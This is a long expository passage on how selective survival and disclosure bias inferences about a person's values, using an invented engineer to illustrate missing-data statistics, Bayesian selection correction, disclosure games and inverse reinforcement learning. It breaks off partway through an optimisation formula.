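# Selective evidence when inferring a person's values from their recorded output

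## What a person's record is and how it comes to be selected

Inferring a person's values from recorded output means working out what mattered to them from what they wrote, said or did. Biographers, historians, families at a hospital bedside and programs that try to answer on a person's behalf all do this, and almost none of them see everything the person produced. The *record is* the part of a person's output that survives. The *sample* is the part of the record that a reader or model has to work with. The *selection rule* is the process that determines which items the person produces, which ones last and which ones reach the reader. When that process favours some kinds of item over others, the sample can mislead even a careful reader who quotes every line correctly.

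Vera Lund, an invented example, was a civil engineer who lived most of her life in one river town. Between 1984 and 2024 she wrote 100 essays for a political magazine, 600 letters to her sister and some 1,300 posts on the town's online forum. A historian of the magazine reads twenty of the essays, in which Lund attacks planning boards, licensing rules and a library that withdrew a novel. He concludes that she valued personal independence above everything else. A neighbour's daughter, who is writing a local history, reads twenty letters and posts. In these, Lund turns down a job in Singapore because her parents are getting old, fights to keep the school open and scolds newcomers who ignore the town's flood customs. The daughter concludes that loyalty to family and place came first and that independence hardly mattered to her. Both readers are honest, and neither ignored passages that didn't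 fit their conclusion.

The magazine bought polemics against regulation and the sister wrote mostly about family, so each audience drew out a different side of Lund. But the dates also differ, with most of the essays written before 2000 and all the posts after 2008. The forty items don't show whether she cared about both things throughout, her priorities changed over the decades, or the essays simply gave an editor what he wanted.

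### Values, opinions, moods and performances

The two readers disagree about Lund's values, and the word needs a narrower meaning here than its everyday one. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. People feel strongly about them and use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. The paper lists ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The historian's verdict on Lund concerns self-direction, which covers independent thought and action. The daughter's concerns tradition and benevolence, which means care for the people one is close to.

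On this account, a person is characterised by how they rank their values. Nearly everyone attaches some importance to both freedom and family, and most actions promote several values and hinder others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but hinder hedonism, self-direction and stimulation to some extent. A reader therefore learns more about Lund's ranking from the letter about Singapore than from a dozen essays against planning boards, because in Singapore she had to choose between her independence and her parents. In a shorter statement of the theory, Schwartz (2022) adds that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A sample from one setting can therefore show one value strongly and leave out a competing one.

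An opinion is a view about a particular thing, such as a law or a library's decision, and people can hold the same opinion because of different values. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer basic priorities from answers to specific opinion questions. Someone who names free speech as the most important goal for the country is probably tolerant and open-minded, he writes, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Opinions also change with circumstances. He cites a study of a well-known four-item test of "materialist" values, in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" increased the number of people classed as materialists when unemployment was high and reduced it when inflation was high. To infer values from opinions, he writes, a researcher would have to ask about many topics across many areas of life and then look for consistency,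 which may not exist. He considers this method too long for a general survey and too likely to fail, so he proposes measuring basic values directly, with questions about goals that apply across situations. A reader of old papers cannot send their author a questionnaire and has to infer values from opinions, so a sample that covers many subjects is more useful than a long one on a single subject.

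Moods change even faster. If Lund wrote in the week of her father's funeral that nothing in the town was worth saving, the sentence is good evidence of how she felt that week but poor evidence of what she valued over her life.

A performance is an expression that the audience shapes, and it can be stronger than the view the person actually holds. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) interviewed a man who had posted strong stances on the Black Lives Matter movement because his social circle expected them, though he held no strong opinion on the issue. In their survey of 390 American adults, 29% reported amplifying their real opinions on social media. How strongly someone states a view is therefore weak evidence of how much it matters to them when the reader does not know who the audience was.

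### The stages of selection

Selection begins when people choose what to express and to whom, before there is any record to preserve. Das and Kramer, in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% of them held back something they had already written. Users held back posts more often than comments, and the researchers considered the perceived audience central to the decision. Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay silent when they believed few of their contacts agreed with them, when they posted rarely and when their audience was large. Others softened what they said. One respondent, afraid of accusations of antisemitism, posted milder opinions about Palestine instead of calling for a ceasefire. These accounts are self-reports from a single point in time, so they cannot establish what causes the silence. The platform also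 matters. Interviewees described anonymous Reddit as a freer place, while one respondent kept all personal beliefs off LinkedIn for fear of employers, so anyone who later read only the LinkedIn account would think this person had few convictions.

A person's record also depends on which posts and pages stay online. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of a sample of webpages from 2013 were gone by October 2023. It also tracked nearly 5 million tweets from the spring of 2023, and 18% were no longer public by mid-June. In 60% of those cases the whole account had disappeared, gone private or been suspended; in the rest the author had deleted the single tweet. When an account goes, a whole platform drops out of the person's record and the gap is easy to notice, but single deletions, about 7% of all the tweets, leave a record that looks complete. In *Empirical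 Understanding of Deletion Privacy*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) surveyed 191 users. About 82% had deleted posts, and the main reason they gave was that time had made the post irrelevant. Such deletions thin out the older parts of a record, which a reader needs to tell whether the person's views have changed.

An editor or a search tool selects from what survives. An editor compiling Lund's selected essays has no room for the letters. A search tool applies a cruder test. BM25, a standard method that *VIBE-Bench* (2026) includes in its comparison of ways to personalise language models, ranks items by the words they share with the question. If the question concerns a new planning law, the tool returns Lund's essays on planning boards. It misses a letter in which she wished somebody had stopped a neighbour whose barn blocked the flood path, because the letter never uses the word "planning".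 Matching by meaning would help here, but *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that even this kind of relevance is an unreliable guide to usefulness, since a close match may be redundant or conflict with other items.

In the last stage, the reader or model gives weight to only some of the sample. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then had a language model fill in Schwartz's values questionnaire on their behalf. For one man, the model scored the importance of a secure and stable country at 2 out of 6, explaining that he did not really think about it. The subject had never come up in his chats, and his own answer had been 5. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt himself. A missing topic does not always lead to this error. Another participant had not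 discussed national security either, but the model inferred the right score from his strategy games and his reading on AI risk. Across the group, though, the model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. A model with the same bias would still lean towards the historian's conclusion even if it read everything Lund wrote.

### Who draws the inference

A human reader brings background that no file contains, such as what the magazine paid for and what sisters usually write to each other about. But human readers also get tired, remember vivid pages best and have trouble noticing when a writer has held back. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said she would not know if someone had toned down an opinion online, because she takes posts at face value.

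Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms infer a person's goals from choices instead of prose. Given a series of situations and the action the person took in each, they search for a reward function, a numerical description of the person's goals, under which those actions make sense. If Lund refused three jobs abroad, a reward function that ranks closeness to family above income and novelty explains the refusals better than the reverse ranking. The result depends on assumptions about how well she pursues her goals and which options she had. If the data omit a fourth job abroad, which she accepted, the best-fitting reward function will overstate how much she values closeness to family.

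A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Persona conditioning means giving it material about a person so that it answers as that person would. The simplest way is to put the material in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), the prompt contains a participant's details, up to seven earlier messages with that person's ratings, and instructions to simulate the participant and stay faithful to those ratings when predicting the next one. For a longer history, a model can first compress everything into a short profile. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) distinguishes this method from retrieval, in which a search tool fetches the few passages that seem relevant to the current question. A profile is selected in advance, whereas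 retrieval makes a new selection for each question, so the same model may work from Lund's essays for one question and her letters for the next.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the person's output. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) does this with GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, using training examples that pair a question, plus details such as the participant's age and the interview date, with the participant's answer. The method needs a lot of data from one person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it also risks overfitting, which means that the model learns the quirks of its examples too closely. If those examples are all magazine essays, the model learns Lund only as Lund appears in the magazine.

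Some methods, such as the one in *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026), fall between prompting and fine-tuning. This one leaves the language model unchanged and learns a list of 128 numbers for each person from that person's posts. A small added network turns the list into 24 vectors, which are placed before the prompt and act like an instruction without words. Cho and Cheong had the conditioned model answer everyday questions and checked whether its answers revealed the right personality type, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.75 on people from an online personality forum, while pasting five of the person's posts into the prompt scored 0.59. On a collection of essays with questionnaire results, both methods scored 0.56. The study tested personality, not values, and it also selected from each person's record by dropping posts shorter than 80 characters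 and keeping at most 64 per person.

The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that when a person has little history of their own, some systems supplement it with other people's records. A confident answer in Lund's name may then be based partly on what people similar to Lund have written.

### Three ways for items to go missing

How much damage a selection rule does depends on what the selection is based on. Statisticians use a classification that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which Lund's essays and letters can illustrate, leaving aside her forum posts. If 80 of her 100 essays and 180 of her 600 letters put independence first, then 260 of the 700 items do, or 37%.

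Items are *missing completely at random* when every item has the same chance of being lost. For example, a burst pipe ruins a third of Lund's boxes, which she had filled in no particular order. The share among the surviving items stays close to 37%, so the reader just has fewer items to work from.

Items are, confusingly, called *missing at random* when the chance of loss depends only on things the reader can observe. Suppose libraries keep 90 of Lund's essays, but only 60 of the letters survive in an attic, and within each group the losses are unrelated to content. Independence now comes first in about 72 essays and 18 letters, or 60% of the 150 surviving items, which makes the historian seem right. A reader who knows how many essays and letters Lund wrote can correct for the losses by giving each surviving letter more weight, which brings the figure back to 37%.

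Items are *missing not at random* when the chance of loss depends on the missing content itself, even after the reader has allowed for everything observable. Suppose all the essays and letters survive until Lund's sister burns 150 of the letters in which Lund longs to leave town. Of the 450 letters that remain, 30 put independence first, so the share of letters that do so falls from 30% to 7%. The reader cannot detect this change by studying the 450 closely. A numbered list of envelopes would show that 150 letters are gone, but not what they contained. If the sister had marked "complaints" on the list beside each letter she burned, the reader could allow for the loss, so whether items count as missing not at random depends partly on what the reader knows.

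In symbols, let *x* stand for the contents of all the items, *x*_obs for the part the reader can observe, and *r* for the pattern of which items survive:

- Missing completely at random: P(*r* | *x*) = P(*r*)
- Missing at random: P(*r* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*_obs)
- Missing not at random: P(*r* | *x*) still depends on the unobserved part of *x*

Real records of preference tend to fall in the last group. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied users of an internet radio service who could rate songs whenever they liked. The researchers also asked them to rate ten songs picked at random, and compared the two sets of ratings for 5,400 people. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate. When someone rated the same song both ways, the two ratings usually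 agreed well, so the gap came mainly from which songs people chose to rate and hardly at all from inconsistency. About 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% songs they hated, and only 37% songs they felt neutral about. If people write about their convictions in the same way, a record will overstate how strongly they felt about things in general, because it leaves out the things they were indifferent to.

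### What she valued, and what should guide a decision

Suppose the burned letters are recovered, every post survives, and the whole record shows conclusively that Lund put independence first until her mid-fifties and closeness to family and town after that. At 80, after a stroke, she can no longer say what she wants. Her relatives must choose between a flat of her own in the city, with visiting nurses, and a room in her sister's house.

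What Lund valued, and when, is a descriptive question. It has an answer even if no one can find it, and better evidence brings readers closer to it. But more letters would not settle which of those values should guide the choice, because that question is normative. Two relatives could agree on every fact about Lund and still disagree about the room. One may hold that her latest priorities count because they are the ones she has now, while the other may hold that thirty years of prizing independence weigh more than a preference she formed late, when she was already growing frail.

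The two questions are easy to confuse because the same practice can answer either. A relative who reads only the last ten years of Lund's letters may be estimating what she thinks now, believing that recent letters are the best evidence of it. Or the relative may already have decided that only her present values matter. Evidence about how fast people's values change can show that the estimate is poor, but it has much less bearing on whether the younger or the older Lund's wishes should count.

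## What the statistics allow from a selected record

Probability theory gives an exact account of how a selected sample bears on the question of what Lund valued. Bayes' rule, the basic formula for learning from evidence, starts with the probability a reader gave each possible answer beforehand and multiplies it by how probable that answer makes the evidence. When someone has selected the sample, the evidence consists of two facts. Lund wrote these things, and these things, out of everything she wrote, reached the reader. A naive reader uses only the fact that she wrote them. Let *v* stand for one possible answer and *s* for the contents of the sample:

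- Naive reader: P(*v* | *s*) ∝ P(*v*) × P(*s* | *v*)
- Reader who allows for selection: P(*v* | *s* shown) ∝ P(*v*) × P(*s* | *v*) × P(*s* shown | *s*, *v*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to," so the reader calculates the product for every possible answer and then scales the results to add up to 1. The last factor is the selection rule, and selection neglect means leaving it out.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, illustrate the mistake with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the host chooses evenly when he has a choice, switching to door 2 wins two times in three. He had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1, so door 3 is twice as likely to open in the first case. A naive contestant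 only rules out door 3 and gives the other two even odds.

Naive updating gives the right answer only when the chance of receiving a piece of information is the same in every possible world that fits it. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, a generalization of missing at random. Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely, and that in some situations no selection rule can satisfy it. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of someone who rolls a die and reports either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". On hearing "1 to 4", a naive listener gives a roll of 3 a probability of 1/4, but the correct figure is 1/6 if the speaker tosses a coin whenever both reports would be true. No rule for choosing between the reports makes naive updating correct for both. A roll of 3 would always have to produce "1 to 4", because a roll of 1 does, and also always have to produce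 "3 to 6", because a roll of 6 does.

Rubin showed that a Bayesian analysis of incomplete data may ignore the process that caused the losses if the items are missing at random and the parameters of that process are distinct from the quantity of interest. Someone reading a person's old papers can easily overlook the requirement of distinctness. If Lund had prized privacy, she might have burned half her papers without looking at them. The losses would not have depended on what each letter said, but the amount missing would still be evidence about her values. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) warn that researchers have used the term inconsistently, and that in general an analysis should account for the pattern of missing values as well as the values that remain.

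### Five statements out of a hundred

Suppose Lund made 100 statements about a proposed flood wall, *K* of them in favour. A reader who knows nothing about her view starts by treating every value of *K* from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The reader then receives five statements, all in favour. They might come from a clerk who drew five at random, an editor who had room for five and picked favourable ones, or an advocate who presented every favourable statement.

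The naive part of the calculation is the same for all three. If *K* of the 100 statements are in favour, the chance that these particular five are all among them is C(*K*,5)/C(100,5), where C(*n*,5) is the number of ways to choose five things from *n*. The three differ in the chance that the selector would have shown exactly these five.

| Selector | Chance of showing these five, given that they are in favour | Expected share in favour | Probability that most of the 100 are in favour |
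|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1/C(100,5), whatever *K* is | 86.4% | 98.6% |
| Editor | 1/C(*K*,5), which shrinks as *K* grows | 52.5% | 52% |
| Advocate | 1 if *K* is 5, otherwise 0 | 5% | 0% |

The clerk's factor is the same for every *K*, so it cancels and the naive answer is correct. On average, six-sevenths of the 95 unseen statements, or about 81, are in favour, and the five visible ones bring the total to 86.

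When the editor chooses the statements, the two parts cancel. If the record contains more favourable statements, these five are more likely to be favourable, but the editor is less likely to choose these five from among them, by exactly the same proportion. Every *K* from 5 to 100 therefore remains equally likely, with an average of 52.5. The reader started with an average of 50 and has learned only that Lund made at least five favourable statements.

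The advocate would have shown a sixth favourable statement if one had existed, so *K* must be 5. The same five quotations, all accurate, support estimates of 86%, 52.5% and 5%.

A reader who doesn't know who made the selection can treat the selector's identity as uncertain too, and the sample is then evidence about the selector as well as about Lund. Averaged over all values of *K*, the clerk would produce five favourable statements one time in six, while the editor would produce them for 96 of the 101 possible values. If the reader begins with even odds between the two, the odds after seeing the sample are almost six to one for the editor, and the expected share in favour falls to about 58%, so the quotations lose most of their force as evidence.

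Selection is often less complete than this. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022), a computer drew balls from a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. It showed participants every red draw but each blue draw with only a 10% chance. If 40 of the balls are red, fifty draws produce on average 20 red and 30 blue, and a participant sees all 20 red but only 3 blue. The naive likelihood is then θ²⁰(1 − θ)³, where θ is the share of red balls in the urn, and 60 is the best of the three guesses. A participant who knows the rule and the number of draws can work out that 30 draws were blue and use θ²⁰(1 − θ)³⁰, which makes 40 the best guess. Participants who knew the rule made roughly this correction, while those who did not know it mostly judged as if they had seen every draw.

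### When a reader should assume the worst

The estimate of 5% is the right response to someone with the advocate's motives and resources, even though it looks harsh. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but cannot lie. If he announces that the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because he would have announced seven if it held seven. If he announces nothing, they should assume that the box is empty.

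*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the general result that a salesman who can conceal facts but cannot misstate them gains nothing by hiding anything when he and the buyer each respond as well as possible to the other. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the process as unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it, so silence marks a firm as second-best or worse. The second-best firm then has a reason to disclose, and the same reasoning applies to each firm below it. A sceptical reader therefore ends up fully informed, provided the people choosing what to disclose know that the reader is sceptical.

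The argument requires the reader to know how much evidence the selector had. In Milgrom's model the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open the case in which the number of facts is uncertain. In the flood-wall example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the advocate had found only five of Lund's statements, by accident, and presented them because all five were favourable. Otherwise the advocate had all 100. Five random finds are all favourable one time in six, while a full set of 100 contains exactly five favourable statements only one time in 101. Limited access is therefore now more likely than full access, and the expected share of favourable statements rises from 5% to 58%.

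Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces this point to a 1985 model by Dye, in which a sender may or may not hold a single piece of evidence. Senders with poor evidence keep quiet and hide among those who have none. Gao extends the analysis to large collections and finds that the sender's best strategy is to imitate someone with a better case, by dropping items until the rest looks like that person's complete data. An editor who wants to portray Lund as a champion of independence could print all 180 letters that put it first, along with 45 of the others. Independence would then come first in 80% of the 225 printed letters, and the volume would look like the complete correspondence of a woman who wrote less and cared more about independence. Including some awkward letters therefore does not prove that the selection was honest. In Gao's model, imitation benefits senders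 who have a lot of material and unfavourable facts. Those with little material, or with favourable facts, disclose everything and still meet suspicion.

The argument also fails when disclosure takes money or effort. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that a manager who must pay to disclose reveals only sufficiently good news, even when investors know that he is informed. A biographer who must transcribe and annotate each letter has a similar reason to leave out minor items. Silence is also harder to interpret when the sender is unsure what the audience wants to hear, a situation discussed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Lund may have said nothing about the flood wall to new neighbours because she could not tell which side they were on. The argument also assumes that whoever selected the record wanted to persuade. Letters ruined by damp in an attic were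 not selected that way, so a reader who assumed they were all unfavourable would be too sceptical. Readers often err towards trust instead, and *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many were not sceptical enough about what a sender had withheld.

Milgrom also considers a salesman whose buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, which is the editor's position. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. This conclusion is uninformative when statements are simply for or against, but it can be very informative when they differ in strength. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows this by comparing a few random observations with the same number of top observations from a larger batch. Suppose each of Lund's letters expresses her real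 level of support for the wall plus some noise from mood and audience, and the noise follows a bell curve with a known spread. The most enthusiastic of ten letters will on average exceed her real level by 1.54 standard deviations of the noise, but this excess has a standard deviation of only 0.59 in the same units, compared with 1 for a random letter. A reader who knows that the editor chose the top letter out of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than a random letter would give.

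Whether selection helps the reader depends on the shape of the noise. With exponential noise, where extreme values are more common, selection always reduces what the reader can learn. Di Tillio and colleagues also find that uncertainty about the size of the batch tends to hurt the reader, though a selected sample can still be more informative than a random one. A literary executor may know how many letters an editor read, but someone who comes across a quotation online almost never knows how much material it was chosen from.

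### Weighting the survivors

When items are missing at random, a reader can correct for the losses by weighting the survivors. Suppose a writer produced 60 op-eds, 80% of them in favour of some policy, and 40 letters, 30% of them in favour. Newspapers keep good files, so 90% of the op-eds survive, but only 10% of the letters do. On average, the survivors are 54 op-eds, about 43 in favour, and four letters, about one in favour. About 77% of the surviving texts are therefore in favour, compared with 60% of the full output (48 op-eds and 12 letters out of 100 texts).

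Inverse-probability weighting counts each surviving document as one divided by its chance of surviving. Each op-ed counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 op-eds, and each letter as 1/0.1, or ten letters. *On weighting approaches for missing data* (2013) describes the result as a "pseudo-population" of weighted copies. The 54 op-eds now represent 60 and the four letters represent 40, which brings the estimate back to 60% on average. If older documents survive less often, a reader can weight by date in the same way.

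The drawback is that four letters now carry 40% of the weight. If none of the four is in favour, the estimate drops to 48%, which would happen about 22% of the time even if the letters survived purely by chance. Each favourable letter raises the estimate by ten points. By a standard measure, the effective sample size, the 58 weighted texts are equivalent to about 21 equally weighted ones.

A few heavily weighted items can strongly affect an estimate. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* examines blood tests that doctors had ordered for only some patients. For one marker of heart damage, 8.0% of the results were positive, and weighting for who received the test raised the estimate to 11.1%. But the 4,608 results had an effective sample size of only 1,363, and when the researchers capped the most extreme weights, the estimate fell to 8.6%.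 For another marker, 626 cases had an estimated chance of less than 1% of being tested, and doctors had tested only three of them. Weighting cannot make up for a group that is almost entirely absent. If the four letters that stand in for 40 had also been lost, the reader would know only about op-eds.

Weighting also fails if someone destroyed letters because of what they said. Suppose a relative who supported the policy kept three of the 12 favourable letters and one of the 28 unfavourable ones. Four of the 40 letters survive, as before, so each still gets a weight of ten. The three favourable letters now stand in for 30, and the weighted estimate is 78% instead of 60%. To correct this, the reader would need separate survival rates for favourable letters (one in four) and unfavourable ones (one in 28). The reader cannot work these out from the surviving texts, because chance losses from a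 collection that was three-quarters favourable would typically leave the same mix.

### Estimates when content affected survival

One response is to use worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed to avoid assumptions about what is missing. Of the 100 texts in the original op-ed example, 58 survive and about 44 of those are in favour. The true share in favour must lie between 44%, if all 42 missing texts were against the policy, and 86%, if all 42 were in favour. The reader needs to know only how many items are missing, and the interval is as wide as the missing share. In the flood-wall example, five favourable statements out of 100 give bounds of 5% and 100%. The sceptical reader chooses the lower bound, and only the assumptions about the advocate's motives and access justify that choice.

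For a single missing item, the bounds may exclude nothing. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, describe a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is always correct. A patient's result is missing. The probability that the patient is healthy is 99% only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. If only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill, and if only negative ones do, the patient is certainly healthy. If we know nothing about the process that removes results, the probability of illness can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept this indeterminacy and propose a rule that gives the whole range of probabilities. Later information about the process can narrow the range but never contradict it.

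Bounds this wide may be too cautious to be useful, since a reader usually knows something about how the losses happened. The reader can use that knowledge in a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the op-eds were lost at random, so 48 of the 60 were in favour, and one of the four surviving letters is in favour. If letters of both kinds were equally likely to survive, about ten of the 40 were in favour, and the overall share in favour is 58%. If favourable letters were four times as likely to survive as the others, only about three of the 40 were in favour, and the share is 51%. If they were a quarter as likely to survive, the share is 71%. Most of the output therefore supported the policy unless favourable letters were more than about six times as likely to survive. To judge whether that is plausible, the reader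 needs evidence from outside the letters, such as a relative's account of what the family burned and why.

Selection models go further and try to estimate the strength of the selection from the data. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman, whose 1979 work, as Di Tillio and colleagues note, already covered both selection by the people under study and selection by the analyst. It combines a model of what items contain with a model of which items survive, and allows the two to be correlated. For letters scored by how strongly they favour a policy, the central equation is:

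E(*y* | survives, *z*) = μ + *c* × λ(*z*)

Here *y* is a letter's score, μ is the true average score, *z* summarises the circumstances that affected the letter's survival, and *c* measures how strongly survival depended on content. The inverse Mills ratio, λ(*z*), is close to zero for letters that were almost certain to survive and grows as survival becomes less likely. The analyst first estimates each letter's chance of survival, then uses λ to separate the true average from the effect of selection.

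Separating them requires something that affected which letters survived but not what they said. Suppose Lund's sister kept the letters from even-numbered years at home and those from odd-numbered years at a cousin's house, which she could visit only at Christmas. Each house began with 300 letters. She burned 75 at home, and 7% of the rest put independence first. She burned 15 at the cousin's, and 26% of the rest put independence first. People's values don't alternate between even and odd years, so the difference must come from the burning. If we extend the trend from 25% burned, through 5%, to none, we get about 30%, which is the true share in Lund's letters. Heckman's method extrapolates in the same way, but with a bell curve instead of a straight line.

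The method therefore needs a list of the missing letters with some information about each, and a factor such as the storage place. It also assumes that the unobserved influences on content and survival follow a joint bell curve. Without such a factor, the estimate would depend almost entirely on that assumption. Private papers rarely come with both the list and the factor.

### Examples chosen at random, to teach or to persuade

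How far a reader can generalise from a few examples also depends on who chose them and why. Suppose a reader sees three statements in which Lund opposes a ban, and all three concern books. She may have opposed only book bans, or she may have opposed bans of every kind, a tenth of them on books. If someone drew the three at random from all the bans she opposed, the chance that all three would concern books is certain in the first case and one in a thousand in the second. The evidence then favours the first explanation by a thousand to one. The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths use the term *strong sampling* when examples are drawn from the category the reader is trying to identify.

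Under *weak sampling*, someone chooses cases without regard to the category, then finds out whether they belong to it. For example, an interviewer for a library journal might have asked Lund about three book bans and written down her answers. She would have opposed all three on either view, so her answers give no reason to prefer one view to the other.

A teacher chooses examples to help the learner reach the right conclusion. A teacher who wanted to convey that Lund opposed all bans would have included one on alcohol or public meetings, so three book bans from a teacher are even stronger evidence that she opposed only book bans than three drawn at random. A campaigner against library censorship would have quoted her on the three book bans whatever she thought about alcohol, so the reader learns nothing about whether she opposed other bans. Algorithms that infer people's goals from their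 choices face a related problem when they cannot see which options a person had.

The same distinction determines what a reader may conclude from an omission. The language model that underrated national security in the study by Yun and colleagues treated one man's casual messages as if they covered everything he cared about. The historian made a similar mistake with the magazine, which would have contained little about Lund's parents or her town however much she loved them. If he had instead searched all her papers for times she gave up money or comfort for something else, and found none involving her family, that absence would have been evidence against the daughter's reading.

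## Inverse reinforcement learning from incomplete records

A count of how often Lund put independence first describes what she wrote, but not the options she was choosing between. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats each item in a record as a choice, so its results depend on how much information the record contains about the circumstances of each choice.

### From choices to a reward function

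In IRL a *state* is the situation a person is in, and an *action* is something they can do there. The reward function gives each action in each state a number, which is higher the more the person wants the result. The algorithm also works out an *action value*, *Q*(*s*,*a*), which is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards if they choose well. Later rewards usually count for less. For Lund, the value of accepting the job in Singapore includes a higher salary at once and years away from her parents later.

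People do not always take the best action, so the algorithm needs a model of how they choose. A common one is the *Boltzmann*, or noisily rational, model:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*,*a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*,*a*′))

The sum runs over every action *a*′ open to the person, and β measures how reliably they pick better actions over worse ones. If β is zero they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost never choose a worse option. With two options and β set to 1, a person takes the better one 75% of the time when the gap in value is 1.1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

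IRL runs this model in reverse, adjusting a reward function until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under it. Suppose Lund received four similar job offers from abroad and refused three. The best-fitting reward gap between refusing and accepting is then ln 3, or about 1.1. If the record omits the offer she accepted, she seems to have refused every time, and the fit keeps improving however large the gap becomes. The analyst has to impose some limit on the gap, and the estimate then depends more on that limit than on Lund's recorded choices.

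Even a complete record of such choices reveals only β multiplied by the gap. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks the same as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully, so analysts often fix β at 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that the Boltzmann model also leaves some features of the reward function undetermined. This does little harm if the model is right, because every reward function that fits perfectly ranks all courses of action in the same order. But Skalse and Abate also show that a very slight error in the model of choice can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards, and they regard the Boltzmann model as far too simple to describe people exactly.

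### Writing as a series of choices

Writing can be modeled in the same way. The state is the topic and the audience, and the action is the statement the writer makes or the decision to say nothing. A statement may be rewarding both because it expresses what the writer cares about and because the audience likes it.

Lund put independence first in 80% of her essays and 30% of her letters. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model turns these shares into value gaps of 1.39 in favour of independence when she wrote for the magazine and 0.85 against it when she wrote to her sister. Let *v* be the part of the gap that comes from Lund's own values, and let *m* and *f* be the pull of the magazine and of her sister:

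- Essays: *v* + *m* = 1.39
- Letters: *v* + *f* = −0.85

The two equations have three unknowns. If Lund's sister had no influence on what Lund wrote, *v* is −0.85 and Lund put family first. If the magazine had no influence, *v* is 1.39 and the historian is right. If the two influenced her equally in opposite directions, *v* is 0.27, a slight preference for independence. More essays and letters would make the two totals more precise but would not separate *v* from the influences. A diary that Lund wrote for nobody would help, because it would show *v* alone.

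If the record does not show who each item was for, the algorithm cannot set up two equations. It uses only the overall count, in which 260 of 700 items put independence first, and fits a single gap of −0.53 that describes neither the essays nor the letters.

### When the record leaves out what the person knew

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in medical data. In its example, treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, treatment B is best for the rest, who have high blood pressure, and the doctors always prescribe correctly. The data set omits blood pressure, so all the patients look alike and the doctors seem to choose B 75% of the time for no reason. At β = 1, standard IRL infers a mild general preference for B, with a reward gap of ln 3, and wrongly counts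 the choices of A as mistakes. The doctors had a strong preference for whichever treatment suited each patient's blood pressure, and no general preference for either one.

The data fit both explanations equally well. An analyst who trusts the data set will blame the doctors, and one who trusts the doctors will suspect that something is missing. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors, and ask how much missing information it would take to make their decisions look right. They give each patient's course of treatment, *n*, its own set of numbers, *z*ₙ, which stands for whatever the doctors knew and the data omit. The method then solves this problem:

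minimise Σ ‖*z*ₙ‖ subject to Σ ‖*a*ₙₜ − π*(*z*ₙ, *x*ₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ

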